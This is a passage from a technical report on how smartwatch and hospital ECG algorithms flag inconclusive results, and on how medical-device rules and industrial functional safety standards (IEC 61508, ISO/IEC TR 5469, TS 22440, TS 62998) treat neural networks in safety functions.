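|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidlich and colleagues | 17% | 14% | 16% | 17% | not tested |
| Mannhart and colleagues, first study | 23% | 16% | 19% | 15% | 26% |
| Mannhart and colleagues, second study | 26% | 18% | 21% | 17% | 24% |
| Abu-Alrub and colleagues | not tested | 9.5% | not tested | 10% | 18.5% |
| Iqhrammullah and colleagues, pooled | no separate figure | 20% | no separate figure | no separate figure | 16% |

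The Apple figure alone ranges from 9.5% to 20%, so the patients and the software version probably matter as much as the brand. Most of the pooled studies did not report the software version, and updates can change the result. Apple, for example, raised the upper heart rate limit for its app's AF check from 120 to 150 beats a minute.

People seem to get fewer inconclusive results at home. In *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation*, 20 people recorded ECGs for a year after a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop the arrhythmia. Of their 3,604 recordings, 185 (5%) were inconclusive. The share may be low because they were in normal rhythm most of the time and had a year to practise.

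#### Why the apps decline

Cardiologists in Basel examined the 133 unclassified recordings for features that might explain the result. They found artefacts such as noise or a drifting baseline in 43% of them, slow electrical conduction in the lower chambers in 28%, extra beats in 24%, pacing by a pacemaker in 23%, a fast heart rate in 16% and a slow one in 11%. Some recordings had several of these features, and the presence of a feature doesn't prove that it caused the result. In the first study by Mannhart and colleagues, 59% of the inconclusive recordings had no identifiable cause.

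Heart-rate limits are the only cause of inconclusive results that manufacturers disclose. According to Iqhrammullah and colleagues, the three best-studied watches don't classify heart rhythms below 50 beats a minute. The upper limit is 150 for Apple, 120 for Samsung and 100 for Withings. Apple has the most inconclusive results in the pooled data despite having the widest range, which suggests that these limits are not the main cause.

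Most of the unclassified recordings contain enough information for a diagnosis. In the pooled studies, clinicians found only about 3% of recordings unreadable. In Basel, all four devices returned an inconclusive result in only one case, so a second recording on another device would usually have produced an answer.

#### Counting inconclusive results as misses

Sensitivity, the share of AF cases that a device detects, depends heavily on how researchers treat the recordings it declines to classify. Abu-Alrub and colleagues published their raw counts, which allow both calculations. Half of their patients were in AF:

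| Watch | Detected | Called normal | Unclassified | Sensitivity without unclassified | Sensitivity if unclassified counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 87 | 7 | 6 | 92.6% | 87% |
| Samsung | 88 | 5 | 7 | 94.6% | 88% |
| Withings | 78 | 2 | 20 | 97.5% | 78% |

The Withings watch has the best sensitivity by the first calculation and the worst by the second. Of the 100 patients in AF, it left 20 unclassified and labelled only two as having a normal rhythm, while the Apple watch labelled seven as normal. This is the usual trade-off between flags and undetected errors, although differences this small could be due to chance. The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts. The paper's own figures without unclassified recordings appear to swap sensitivity and specificity for Apple and Withings.

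Other studies found a larger gap. *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* describes how Racine and colleagues tested the Apple Watch on 734 patients, about a fifth of whom had AF. Sensitivity was 88% excluding unclassified recordings and 69% counting them as errors. Specificity, the share of people without AF whom the watch correctly cleared, fell from 98% to 81%.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* summarises a study by Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues that tested a watch on patients about to receive an electric shock to restore normal heart rhythm. The watch could not classify 27.9% of the first recordings, but a second attempt helped. Sensitivity was 94.6% when patients could repeat an inconclusive recording, compared with 66.2% when unclassifiable recordings counted as wrong. Physicians who read the recordings left only 1.6%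 unclassified.

Whether sensitivity should include flagged recordings depends on what happens after the flag. If the wearer can record again a minute later or send the recording to a doctor, the flag does little harm, and leaving the recording out is reasonable. In a screening programme that follows up only positive results, a person with AF and an inconclusive recording is a missed case.

A pooled figure can hide how individual studies counted inconclusive results. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* gives an overall sensitivity of 95%, compared with 86% in the analysis by Iqhrammullah and colleagues. The first paper includes a sensitivity of 66% for Fitbit, close to the 67% that Weidlich and colleagues obtained by counting inconclusive results as misses, so its overall figure may combine studies that counted them differently.

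#### An algorithm that almost always answers

Weidlich and colleagues also ran their 824 recordings through a neural network from PulseAI, a company listed among the paper's affiliations. The network left only 10 unclassified. With inconclusive results counted as errors, it had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 95%, while the manufacturers' algorithms had sensitivities of 67 to 82% and specificities of 77 to 83%.

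This is a clear improvement, but it changes the kind of error that remains. Patients in AF made about 240 of the recordings, and the network missed AF in roughly 29 of them. At most 10 of those can have been labelled inconclusive, so the network called at least about 19 normal without warning. Cardiologists who read the same recordings detected 98% of the AF cases, so most of these errors were avoidable.

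### Atrial fibrillation in intensive care

Unlike the watch manufacturers, researchers who study uncertainty estimates describe their methods. Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, used ECGs from bedside monitors in the intensive care unit of a Canadian hospital. Labels were scarce, so they first trained a network on ordinary diagnostic ECGs and used it to label 84,614 ten-second segments from intensive care. They then trained a second network on those segments and discarded labels that looked wrong during training.

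For the test, critical care physicians examined 984 other segments, each from a different patient. They labelled 746 as sinus rhythm and 123 as AF or the related atrial flutter. They declined to classify 87, 85 of them because of noise. The remaining 28 showed other rhythms.

Chen and colleagues tried estimating uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and with test-time augmentation. Test-time augmentation runs the network on several copies of the input, each with a random 10% of the signal blanked out. Both methods average the predictions and use their spread as the uncertainty estimate.

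| Method | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 63% | 62% | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 72% | 61% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Test-time augmentation | 66% | 62% | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Both | 77% | 59% | 0.67 | 0.06 |

The two methods together detected about 17 more of the 123 atrial fibrillation (AF) segments, but precision was 59%, so about two in five AF results were still wrong. Calibration was much worse on noisy segments, with an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.19.

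All of these gains come from averaging. The paper gives neither a rejection rate nor an error rate after rejection, so readers can't tell how many errors a threshold would catch or how many good readings it would discard. The only segments rejected in the test were the 9% that the physicians declined to classify, which the table leaves out. A monitor in use would have to handle those segments too.

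The network's uncertainty tended to be significantly higher on the segments that the physicians rejected. Only Monte Carlo dropout, alone or in combination, distinguished these segments from sinus rhythm. This is encouraging, but groups with clearly different averages can still overlap too much for a threshold to separate them.

### Dropping uncertain breathing rates

*A Multifunctional Network with Uncertainty Estimation and Attention-Based Knowledge Distillation* (Rathore, Vijayarangan and colleagues, 2023) does report rejecting uncertain estimates. It estimates breathing rate from a chest-worn ECG sensor and accelerometer, in 32-second windows. The network makes ten passes over each window with Monte Carlo dropout, and the software drops the window if the ten estimates vary too much. Errors are in breaths per minute.

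| Volunteers | Windows tested | Dropped | Mean error before | Mean error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 people doing everyday activities | 814 | 31 (3.8%) | 2.36 | 2.23 |
| 21 men running on a treadmill | 722 | 26 (3.6%) | 2.67 | 2.39 |

The error fell by 5.5% in the first group and 10.5% in the second. However, many of the dropped windows were accurate. Among the runners, 14 of the 26 dropped windows had an error of no more than 2 breaths a minute. Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty estimate is not directly related to the error.

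Dropping windows also can't explain the whole improvement, because the "after" column benefits from averaging ten passes. If dropping alone had reduced the runners' mean error from 2.67 to 2.39, the 26 dropped windows would have had a mean error of about 10.2. The paper also reports that the root mean square error fell from 3.55 to 3.24, which by the same reasoning would give those windows a root mean square error of about 8.3. These two figures are incompatible, since a mean error can't exceed the root mean square error, so averaging must have contributed.

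The volunteers were young and healthy, and a patient with lung disease may breathe in ways absent from the training data. Developers can therefore learn little from the study about how many errors the method would catch on a hospital ward.

### Which of these ran on real edge hardware

The breathing-rate network ran on a workstation with a graphics card. It has 24.8 million weights, and a compressed version still has 12.5 million. At one byte per weight, the compressed version is six times what the larger of the two microcontroller boards in the QUTE tests could store. Rathore and colleagues planned to try the network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. The intensive-care study used recorded data and no edge device.

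In *Atrial Fibrillation Detection on the Embedded Edge*, Akbari, Lei and colleagues (2025) ran an atrial fibrillation detector on an 80 MHz microcontroller with 1 MB of flash and 128 KB of RAM. The network has 17,561 weights and takes the intervals between 41 successive heartbeats as input. One inference takes 143 milliseconds and uses 3.5 millijoules. At 70 beats a minute, running it at every heartbeat would use about 356 joules a day, more than a quarter of the energy in a 100 milliampere-hour battery. Running it once every 40 beats would use about 9 joules a day.

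The detector's accuracy was 98.5%, but the test was lenient. Consecutive windows of 40 intervals started one beat apart, and Akbari and colleagues split them at random into training and test sets, so a test window could share 39 of its 40 intervals with a training window. On 84 patients from another database, accuracy fell to 94.4%. The published counts include a yes or no for all 281,911 test windows, so the network never abstained. Since its output is a probability, a developer could easily add a confidence threshold, but would have to measure the effect on new patients.

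In *Privacy-preserving adaptive arrhythmia monitoring* (2026), Kartali, Koshtrevska and colleagues built a working Android app that receives ECG signals from a chest sensor and classifies each beat on the phone, using a network with only 5,575 parameters. The app analyses the ECG only while the user is still, and after an alert it asks for a second measurement, a fingertip pulse recorded with the phone's camera. Both rules should reduce false alarms, but the first leaves the user unmonitored during exercise, when some arrhythmias appear. Kartali and colleagues measured the network's accuracy offline on an existing dataset and have not validated the app clinically.

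For now, the consumer devices provide the best evidence on flags in real products, even though their manufacturers do not disclose how the flags work.

### How many flags people can handle

A monitor that classifies the rhythm every 30 seconds makes 2,880 classifications a day. If it flags 1% of them, it produces about 29 flags a day. At the 5% seen in home use, it would produce 144, and at the 16% seen in the Basel study, about 460. Those rates come from people who sat still while recording, so a monitor that also records during movement would probably flag more.

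On a ward with 30 such monitors, a flag rate of 1% would produce 864 flags a day, or one every 100 seconds. If each flag sounded an alarm, it would add to alarm fatigue, in which hospital staff who hear too many alarms respond more slowly, turn the volume down or stop responding.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) counted every alarm in five intensive care units over 31 days and found 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Experts reviewed 12,671 of the arrhythmia alarms and judged 89% false. Another 29 audible alarms per bed per day would increase the total by about 15%.

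A flag can also reduce alarms. If a supposed arrhythmia is flagged as probable noise, the monitor can show a silent message and measure again instead of sounding the alarm. Oloko-Oba and colleagues recommend this for results that suggest danger but come from a poor signal. A real arrhythmia could also get the silent message, which is another reason to call someone if the result is still uncertain after the repeat measurement.

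Consumer devices leave clinicians to check the results. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* notes that, for these devices, current European and American guidelines accept a diagnosis of AF only from an ECG that a physician has reviewed, so a watch's warning of an irregular pulse is not enough. Every positive result needs review, as does any inconclusive result that persists.

One way to limit this work is to let patients choose what to send. Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, gave patients Apple Watches after ablation and asked them to record an ECG daily and whenever they had symptoms. Over a year, the typical patient recorded 170 ECGs and sent about 2% of them for review. Three clinicians handled the submissions, normally within 72 hours. That delay is acceptable for following up patients whom doctors already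 know, but too long for an emergency alarm.

### Do flags fall on the sickest patients?

Some of the rules that make a result inconclusive withhold an answer from the patients who most need one. Untreated AF often makes the heart race, so a watch that stops classifying above 100 or 120 beats a minute will leave many cases unclassified. In the trial by Ahluwalia and colleagues, 57% of the submitted ECGs that the watch had labelled "high heart rate" showed AF. Of all 1,093 submitted ECGs, 31% were unclassified, but the rate in everyday use is lower, because patients were more likely to send a recording if the watch had failed to classify it.

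However, people in AF do not always get more flags. In the study by Abu-Alrub and colleagues, the Apple and Samsung watches declined to classify 6 and 7 of the 100 patients in AF, but each declined to classify 13 of the 100 in sinus rhythm. The Withings watch declined to classify 20 patients in AF and 17 in sinus rhythm. The study left out people with pacemakers, who may be harder to classify than people with AF.

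Pacemakers and slow conduction were present in about a quarter of the inconclusive recordings in the Basel study. Drew and colleagues found that both also cause false alarms on hospital monitors, because they widen the main spike of the heartbeat. The Basel study doesn't report how common these features were among the recordings the devices did classify, so it can't show how much they raise the risk of a flag.

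Older people and those with a tremor or a past stroke may find it harder to make a clean recording, according to the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Expert Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021), issued jointly by heart-rhythm societies. Stroke patients particularly need AF detection, because AF may have caused the stroke. The protocol of *WATCH AFib*, a study of smartwatches after unexplained strokes, therefore specifies a separate analysis for patients with severe strokes or lasting problems such as weakness in the dominant arm.

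Flags are also much more common for some people than for others. Among the 20 people who recorded at home for a year, the median share of inconclusive recordings was 2.4%, but a quarter of the people had a share of 10.8% or more. A developer who reports only an average would miss this group.

There is little evidence on other groups. Chen and colleagues could not break down their intensive-care results by age or sex. A fair test would report the share of results flagged and the error rate among accepted results for each group. If a threshold keeps errors equally rare in all groups but flags 3% of one group's results and 30% of another's, the second group gets far less use from the device.

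### What medical-device rules require

A manufacturer has to show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use and group of patients. A watch that wrongly reports "normal" may delay a diagnosis by weeks, while the same error on an intensive-care monitor can kill a patient within minutes. A single permitted failure rate would therefore be far too strict for the watch or far too lax for the monitor.

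Most of the technical detail is in international standards. Following them is usually not legally required, but it is the normal way to satisfy regulators in the United States and the European Union.

#### Risk management: ISO 14971

The current edition of ISO 14971, from 2019, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer lists the ways the device could cause harm, estimates each risk, and compares it with set limits. The standard doesn't supply these limits, so the manufacturer has to set and justify them.

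An invented example shows where a flag fits in. Suppose that, in one patient in 200 each year, a monitor reports normal rhythm throughout an episode of AF. One in 50 of these patients then has a stroke that a correct alarm would have prevented:

risk = 1/200 × 1/50 = 1/10,000 per patient per year

If the monitor flags 60% of these errors and someone acts on every flag, the risk falls to 1 in 25,000. If staff ignore half the flags, it falls only to about 1 in 14,000. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence about both how often the flag appears and how people respond to it.

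The standard also requires the manufacturer to check whether a safeguard creates new risks, which for a flag include alarm fatigue and lost readings. The standard ranks safeguards, with safer design first, protective measures in the device second, and warnings to the user last. A monitor that reacts to doubtful predictions is a protective measure, so it ranks above a warning in the manual about poor accuracy during exercise.

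After taking these steps, the manufacturer must judge whether the overall remaining risk is acceptable, and must keep collecting information once the device is on sale. If the flag rate rises after a software update, for example, the manufacturer should reopen the analysis.

#### Software: IEC 62304

IEC 62304 governs how developers plan, build, test and maintain medical software. The 2006 edition, amended in 2015, sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause. Class A software can't contribute to an unacceptable risk, class B could cause a minor injury, and class C could cause serious injury or death. A higher class requires more documentation and testing. IEC has been working on a second edition, so developers should check which text applies when they start.

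For this classification, the developer has to assume that the software will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an undiscovered bug. A low error rate on test data therefore doesn't move a neural network into a lower class, although a safeguard outside the software can. The standard contains no accuracy target, so a developer can follow every required step and still produce an inaccurate network.

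#### Alarms: IEC 60601-1-8

IEC 60601-1-8, published in 2006 and amended in 2012 and 2020, covers alarm systems in medical electrical equipment. It distinguishes physiological alarms, which concern the patient, from technical alarms, which concern the equipment. A dangerous heart rhythm triggers a physiological alarm, while warnings that an electrode is loose or that the monitor has no valid reading are technical alarms.

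The manufacturer gives each alarm a high, medium or low priority, depending on how badly the patient could be hurt if nobody responds and how soon. The priority is high if the patient could die within moments, while the device may not need an alarm signal if the worst outcome is minor discomfort after a long delay. One doubtful ten-second segment in a stable patient would therefore rarely justify a loud alarm, but several minutes without a valid reading in an unstable patient could. The standard doesn't limit the number of false alarms per day.

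#### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a specific rule for ECG software sold without a prescription. The manufacturer must show in clinical tests that users can make a good enough recording, and report the detector's sensitivity along with either its specificity or its precision. The label must describe situations in which the device may perform worse than expected. Users must also be able to understand the result and know when to seek care. The rule sets no minimum for any of these measures, and the FDA judges the evidence for each product.

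In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance for devices with AI more generally. It covers what an application should contain and how manufacturers should manage the device over its lifetime. It recommends reporting performance for relevant groups of patients, which would show whether errors are more common in some groups. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and this draft is only a proposal, so applicants need to check for a final version.

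Separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, covers changes to AI after approval. A manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance, with the tests that each must pass, and then make them without a new application. The plan could include a new confidence threshold. Changing the threshold affects both how many errors go unflagged and how many flags are raised, so the plan should set limits for both.

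#### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, with transition periods until the end of 2027 or 2028 for certain older devices. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Software must perform reliably and repeatably, and the design must limit the harm from a single fault. The last requirement covers the kind of hardware errors that checksums and error-correcting memory detect, but does not prescribe a method or a detection rate.

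The regulation also sorts software by its possible consequences. Software that informs a diagnosis is normally in class IIa, a middle category, but moves to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it goes on sale.

AI medical devices that need such an assessment also count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The act requires risk management, suitable training data, automatic logging and human oversight. Accuracy must be appropriate for the device's purpose, and the manufacturer must state it in the instructions. This law, too, sets no specific accuracy figure, so the manufacturer must justify its own.

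These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has moved the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices. For separately listed uses, such as AI that decides which emergency patients to treat first, the new date is 2 December 2027.

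The rules for medical devices could change again under a revision that the European Commission proposed in December 2025. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply directly to these devices, but the Medical Device Regulation's own requirements on risk and software still would.

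## What do industrial safety standards require of a device that contains a neural network?

Industrial safety standards, unlike the rules for medical devices, limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. These limits work well for hardware that breaks, but badly when a network makes a wrong prediction on intact hardware. The standards bodies are still writing requirements for wrong predictions of this kind.

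### The four safety integrity levels

Many industries derive their own standards from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions. The second and current edition appeared in April 2010 (IEC, 2010). A manufacturer starts with a risk analysis to determine how much each safety function must reduce the risk. A greater required reduction means a higher safety integrity level (SIL).

For a function that acts often or continuously, each SIL corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. For a function that acts no more than once a year, such as opening a valve to relieve pressure in an emergency, the standard instead limits the average probability that the function fails when needed.

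| Level | PFH | Average time between dangerous failures at the upper limit | Low demand: probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 11 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 114 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,140 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 11,400 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

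These times are for a single safety function. A factory with 100 robot arms, each just meeting SIL 2, would have a dangerous failure about every 14 months.

The limit applies to the complete function. For a robot arm, the function includes the camera, the network, the controller and the switches that cut the power, so the device with the network can account for only part of the limit. The low-demand column doesn't apply here, because a worker approached the robot every 12 to 15 minutes in Kim and colleagues' test.

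No one can claim a failure rate below the SIL 4 range for a single electronic system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1 of the next edition, describes this limit as the lowest rate that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

### The machinery standards

Machine builders more often work with ISO 13849 or IEC 62061. ISO 13849 has five performance levels (PL), from a to e. PL a is less strict than any SIL. PL b and PL c together cover the same PFH range as SIL 1, PL d matches SIL 2, and PL e matches SIL 3. The performance level also depends on the structure of the control system, for example whether a second channel can still stop the machine after the first fails.

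IEC 62061 applies the approach of IEC 61508 to machines and uses SIL 1 to SIL 3. IEC (2026) published an updated version in March 2026. The standard covers how to combine components into a safety function but leaves the design of complex programmable components to IEC 61508. IEC 61508 therefore usually applies when a company develops its own camera with a neural network.

### Hardware failures and diagnostic coverage

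Engineers can predict the failure rate of a large number of chips fairly well, but not when a particular chip will fail. They express the rate in FIT, failures per billion hours of operation. The upper limit is 1,000 FIT for SIL 2 and 100 FIT for SIL 3.

Only dangerous failures count towards these limits, not safe failures such as a needless stop. Automatic checks can turn some dangerous failures into harmless stops. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of the dangerous failure rate that they detect:

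DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the checks detect, and λ_DU is the rate of those they miss. Suppose a chip has 500 FIT of dangerous failures, and checksums and error-correcting memory detect 450 of them. The diagnostic coverage is then 90%, and the undetected 50 FIT are half of what SIL 3 allows for the whole function.

The chip still wouldn't qualify for SIL 3 by itself. The usual route through the standard also considers the safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of all failures that are either safe or detected:

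SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

If the chip also has 500 FIT of safe failures (λ_S), its SFF is 950/1,000, or 95%. A complex chip with an SFF between 90% and 99% can reach at most SIL 2 without redundancy. To reach SIL 3, the designer would have to raise the SFF to at least 99% or add a second channel.

Checks also have to work fast enough to prevent injury. If a person can reach the arm one second after the camera's chip fails, an hourly memory test is too slow.

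Diagnostic coverage refers to hardware failures, and most wrong predictions occur while the hardware is working correctly. A confidence monitor that flags 90% of wrong predictions therefore does not have a diagnostic coverage of 90%.

### Systematic failures

IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacture or operation of the system, and only a change to one of these can remove it. The typical example is a programming error, which the same inputs trigger every time in every copy of the product.

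To address systematic failures, the standard requires the manufacturer to follow a controlled process, from the specification through design and testing to later modifications. It sets no separate numerical limit for these failures. IEC states in the draft that their probability "cannot in general be quantified". Tables list suitable techniques and recommend stricter ones as the SIL rises. A manufacturer that meets all the requirements may claim that the safety function achieves its target.

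### Where does a wrong prediction belong?

By this definition, a wrong prediction by a fault-free network is a systematic failure. The same picture produces the same wrong output in every copy of the camera, and only new weights or a different design can correct it. But a reviewer has no faulty line of code to find. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like in pixels, so the developer trains the network on examples and measures how often it is wrong. In use, the errors look random because they depend on which pictures the network receives.

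Suppose tests show that the camera misses one in 1,000 people who approach the arm, and four people approach every hour. The camera would fail dangerously about once every 250 hours, 4,000 times as often as SIL 2 allows. If the manufacturer treats the errors as systematic, it could follow every step of the process and claim SIL 2 despite its own test results. If it treats them as random, the failure rate is too high for any SIL.

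The calculations for random failures don't fit neural networks well either, because they assume that separate devices mostly fail independently. A network that misses a worker in unusual clothing may miss that worker all day, and a second camera with the same network probably will too.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, favour treating prediction errors as random. They work for Siemens Mobility, a railway supplier, and TÜV Rheinland, which tests and certifies products. They regard a trained network as a statistical model and would allocate part of the allowed rate of random dangerous failures to its errors. An assessor would first have to check the model and confirm that the training data represent the conditions of use.

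Braband and Schäbe give the example of a classifier that sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement. Their example also shows how much a calculated error rate can depend on the assumed distribution. Suppose a sensor gives readings around 0 for an empty floor and around 10 for a person, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 5, the classifier misses about 3 people in 10 million. If the standard deviation is really 1.5, it misses about 4 in 10,000, about 1,500 times as many. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes the true distributions are bell curves. With a camera and a neural network, nobody knows the true distribution.

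Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, take a stricter view of the current standards, concluding that they do not allow a design with an explicit probability of missing its safety requirements. They compare five ways around this and consider an independent safety monitor the most applicable in practice. The monitor checks the network's output or the machine's movement, and stops the system or substitutes a safe value when something goes wrong. The network then counts as ordinary software, and the monitor has to meet the full SIL.

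A confidence score is poorly suited to this role because the same weights produce both the score and the error. At best, a confidence monitor lowers the prediction error rate, which must still fit within the limit. The laser scanner described earlier as a fallback is much closer to what Morikawa and Matsubara have in mind.

The standard also accepts experience from earlier use as evidence, but Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 million hours without a failure for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A thousand devices running day and night would need about four months to reach the first figure and 34 years to reach the second. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that the software and the processor have to stay the same throughout, so retraining the network would reset the count to zero.

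Road vehicles have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards caused by the limited performance of a system that works as designed, such as a camera that produces poor images in low sun. IEC 61508 has no equivalent category.

### What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

The 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence in a table of software design techniques, under fault correction. It gives no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. A manufacturer can still use the technique at those levels, but has to justify the decision and get the assessor's agreement.

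The entry concerns systems that use AI to respond to their own faults, for example by predicting or correcting them. Braband and Schäbe argue that it doesn't cover a network that performs the safety function itself, because the network is then a feature of the system and not a reaction to a fault. Their reading seems reasonable, but it doesn't help developers much, because the edition contains no techniques for choosing training data or for judging whether a trained network is good enough.

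#### The third edition

IEC (2026) lists the third edition of IEC 61508 as still in development, with the final vote on Part 1 closing on 13 November 2026. The votes on Part 2 (hardware) and Part 3 (software) close on the same date. The 61508 Association, an industry group that takes part in the revision, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new edition will probably cover AI in more detail, but mainly by referring to other documents. The 2025 draft of Part 1 sorts AI software into three technology classes taken from a technical report described below. The draft applies to class I, which developers can handle with existing methods. It applies to class II only together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is unfinished. For class III, it only lets manufacturers use the SIL concept for the hardware that runs the software. A chip could therefore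 meet the limits for hardware failures even if there is no way to get the network on it approved.

The draft of the software part is less clear, because its scope clause mentions classes II and III without specifying whether the requirements apply to them. BSI, the British standards body, reproduces the clause in its notice *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Developers will have to check the final wording.

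IEC (2026) also lists new requirements that affect the error checks in a device. They cover diagnostic functions and common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several parts at once. For example, a voltage dip can corrupt both copies of a network on the same chip. The entry on AI for fault correction may well remain, since it is not among the main changes that IEC (2026) lists for the software part.

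### ISO/IEC TR 5469: guidance for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is the main international guidance on AI in safety functions. It says that mature safety standards don't address AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions.

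It classifies each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which describes how much the AI can affect safety. The table gives illustrative examples for a robot arm.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network reports that the camera lens is dirty |
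| B1 | Used only in development, where it can make decisions automatically | A program sets the stopping distances |
| B2 | Used only in development, where it cannot make decisions | A program suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network plans the arm's path, which affects how often the arm has to stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer counts finished parts |

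The technology class describes how well engineers can justify the AI:

- Class I: existing safety standards are sufficient to develop and review it.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can define the properties it needs and find methods to demonstrate them.
- Class III: nobody knows a set of properties and methods that would provide enough assurance.

A network that detects people will probably be class II at best. At level A1, class II requires measures beyond the existing standards, and for class III, according to the report, no known measures would reduce the risk enough. At level D, the AI has no special requirements, provided that it is effectively separated from the safety function. A manufacturer can therefore make compliance much easier by moving the network out of the safety function.

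#### Properties to demonstrate

For class II, the report divides the AI's operation into three stages: collecting data, learning from them, and processing new inputs into outputs. The developer chooses the properties that matter at each stage, sets criteria for them, and selects methods to show that the system meets the criteria. For the camera, a criterion for the data might require enough pictures of people crouching or half hidden, and one for the outputs might limit the share of people missed in fog.

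The properties fall into several groups:

- how much the system decides without a person
- how well people can understand its decisions
- how it copes with a complex or changing environment
- how it resists deliberately misleading inputs
- how hardware problems affect it
- how mature the technology is

The report also discusses countermeasures, including a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits, a switch to another method when a detector finds a problem, and several different networks working together, all of which resemble the monitors and fallbacks described earlier. ISO/IEC also warn that a system that keeps learning in use moves away from its tested behaviour. A drift detector that retrains its network automatically, like the one for cooling fans, would have this problem in a safety function.

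TR 5469 is only guidance. Nemko, a certification company, notes that compliance is voluntary and that nobody can obtain a certificate for TR 5469 alone.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440: the planned requirements

ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440 to succeed TR 5469. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance, and Part 3 examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as intended for use alongside existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace the SIL limits. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, AI and functional safety specialists are writing the series together.

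The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, but the draft can still change considerably. A technical specification is normally voluntary, but if the final text of IEC 61508 keeps its reference to TS 22440, manufacturers with class II software will find it hard to claim compliance without following TS 22440.

### Confidence as part of a sensor's output

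IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, covers safety-related sensors that protect people. It is useful for new types of sensor that have no detailed product standard. As well as "person" or "no person", a sensor can report a measurement with confidence information, which describes how far the controller can rely on the measurement.

For example, a sensor might report that a person is 2.0 metres away, with a specified probability that the true distance is between 1.8 and 2.2 metres. The controller can then use 1.8 metres to decide whether to stop the arm. In fog, the range might widen to 1.2 to 2.8 metres, and the controller would stop the arm earlier. Because the confidence information directly affects the safety function, the manufacturer has to show that it is correct under all the conditions in which the sensor may operate. This applies to a softmax output too, since a value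 between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a correct probability.

Morikawa and Matsubara apply the specification to a network that measures distance. They give this condition for the probability P that the measurement is within its permitted error:

P > 1 − L/D

L is the upper PFH limit, and D is the number of times per hour that the safety function has to act. If the sensor fails with probability 1 − P each time, it fails D · (1 − P) times an hour. The formula follows from requiring this rate to be less than L.

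The specification has six performance classes, from A to F. Morikawa and Matsubara report that the permitted failure probability ranges from about 1 in 400 for class A to 1 in 400 million for class F. They match class E, at 1 in 40 million, to SIL 3. This agrees with the formula if a person approaches four times an hour, since 10^-7 divided by 4 is 2.5 × 10^-8, or 1 in 40 million.

A wider permitted error makes P easier to reach but makes the measurement less useful. If the controller has to allow for an error of 2 metres, the arm must stop when a person is still far away. Morikawa and Matsubara also assume that the errors follow a bell curve, although a network may occasionally be wrong by far more than a bell curve would predict.

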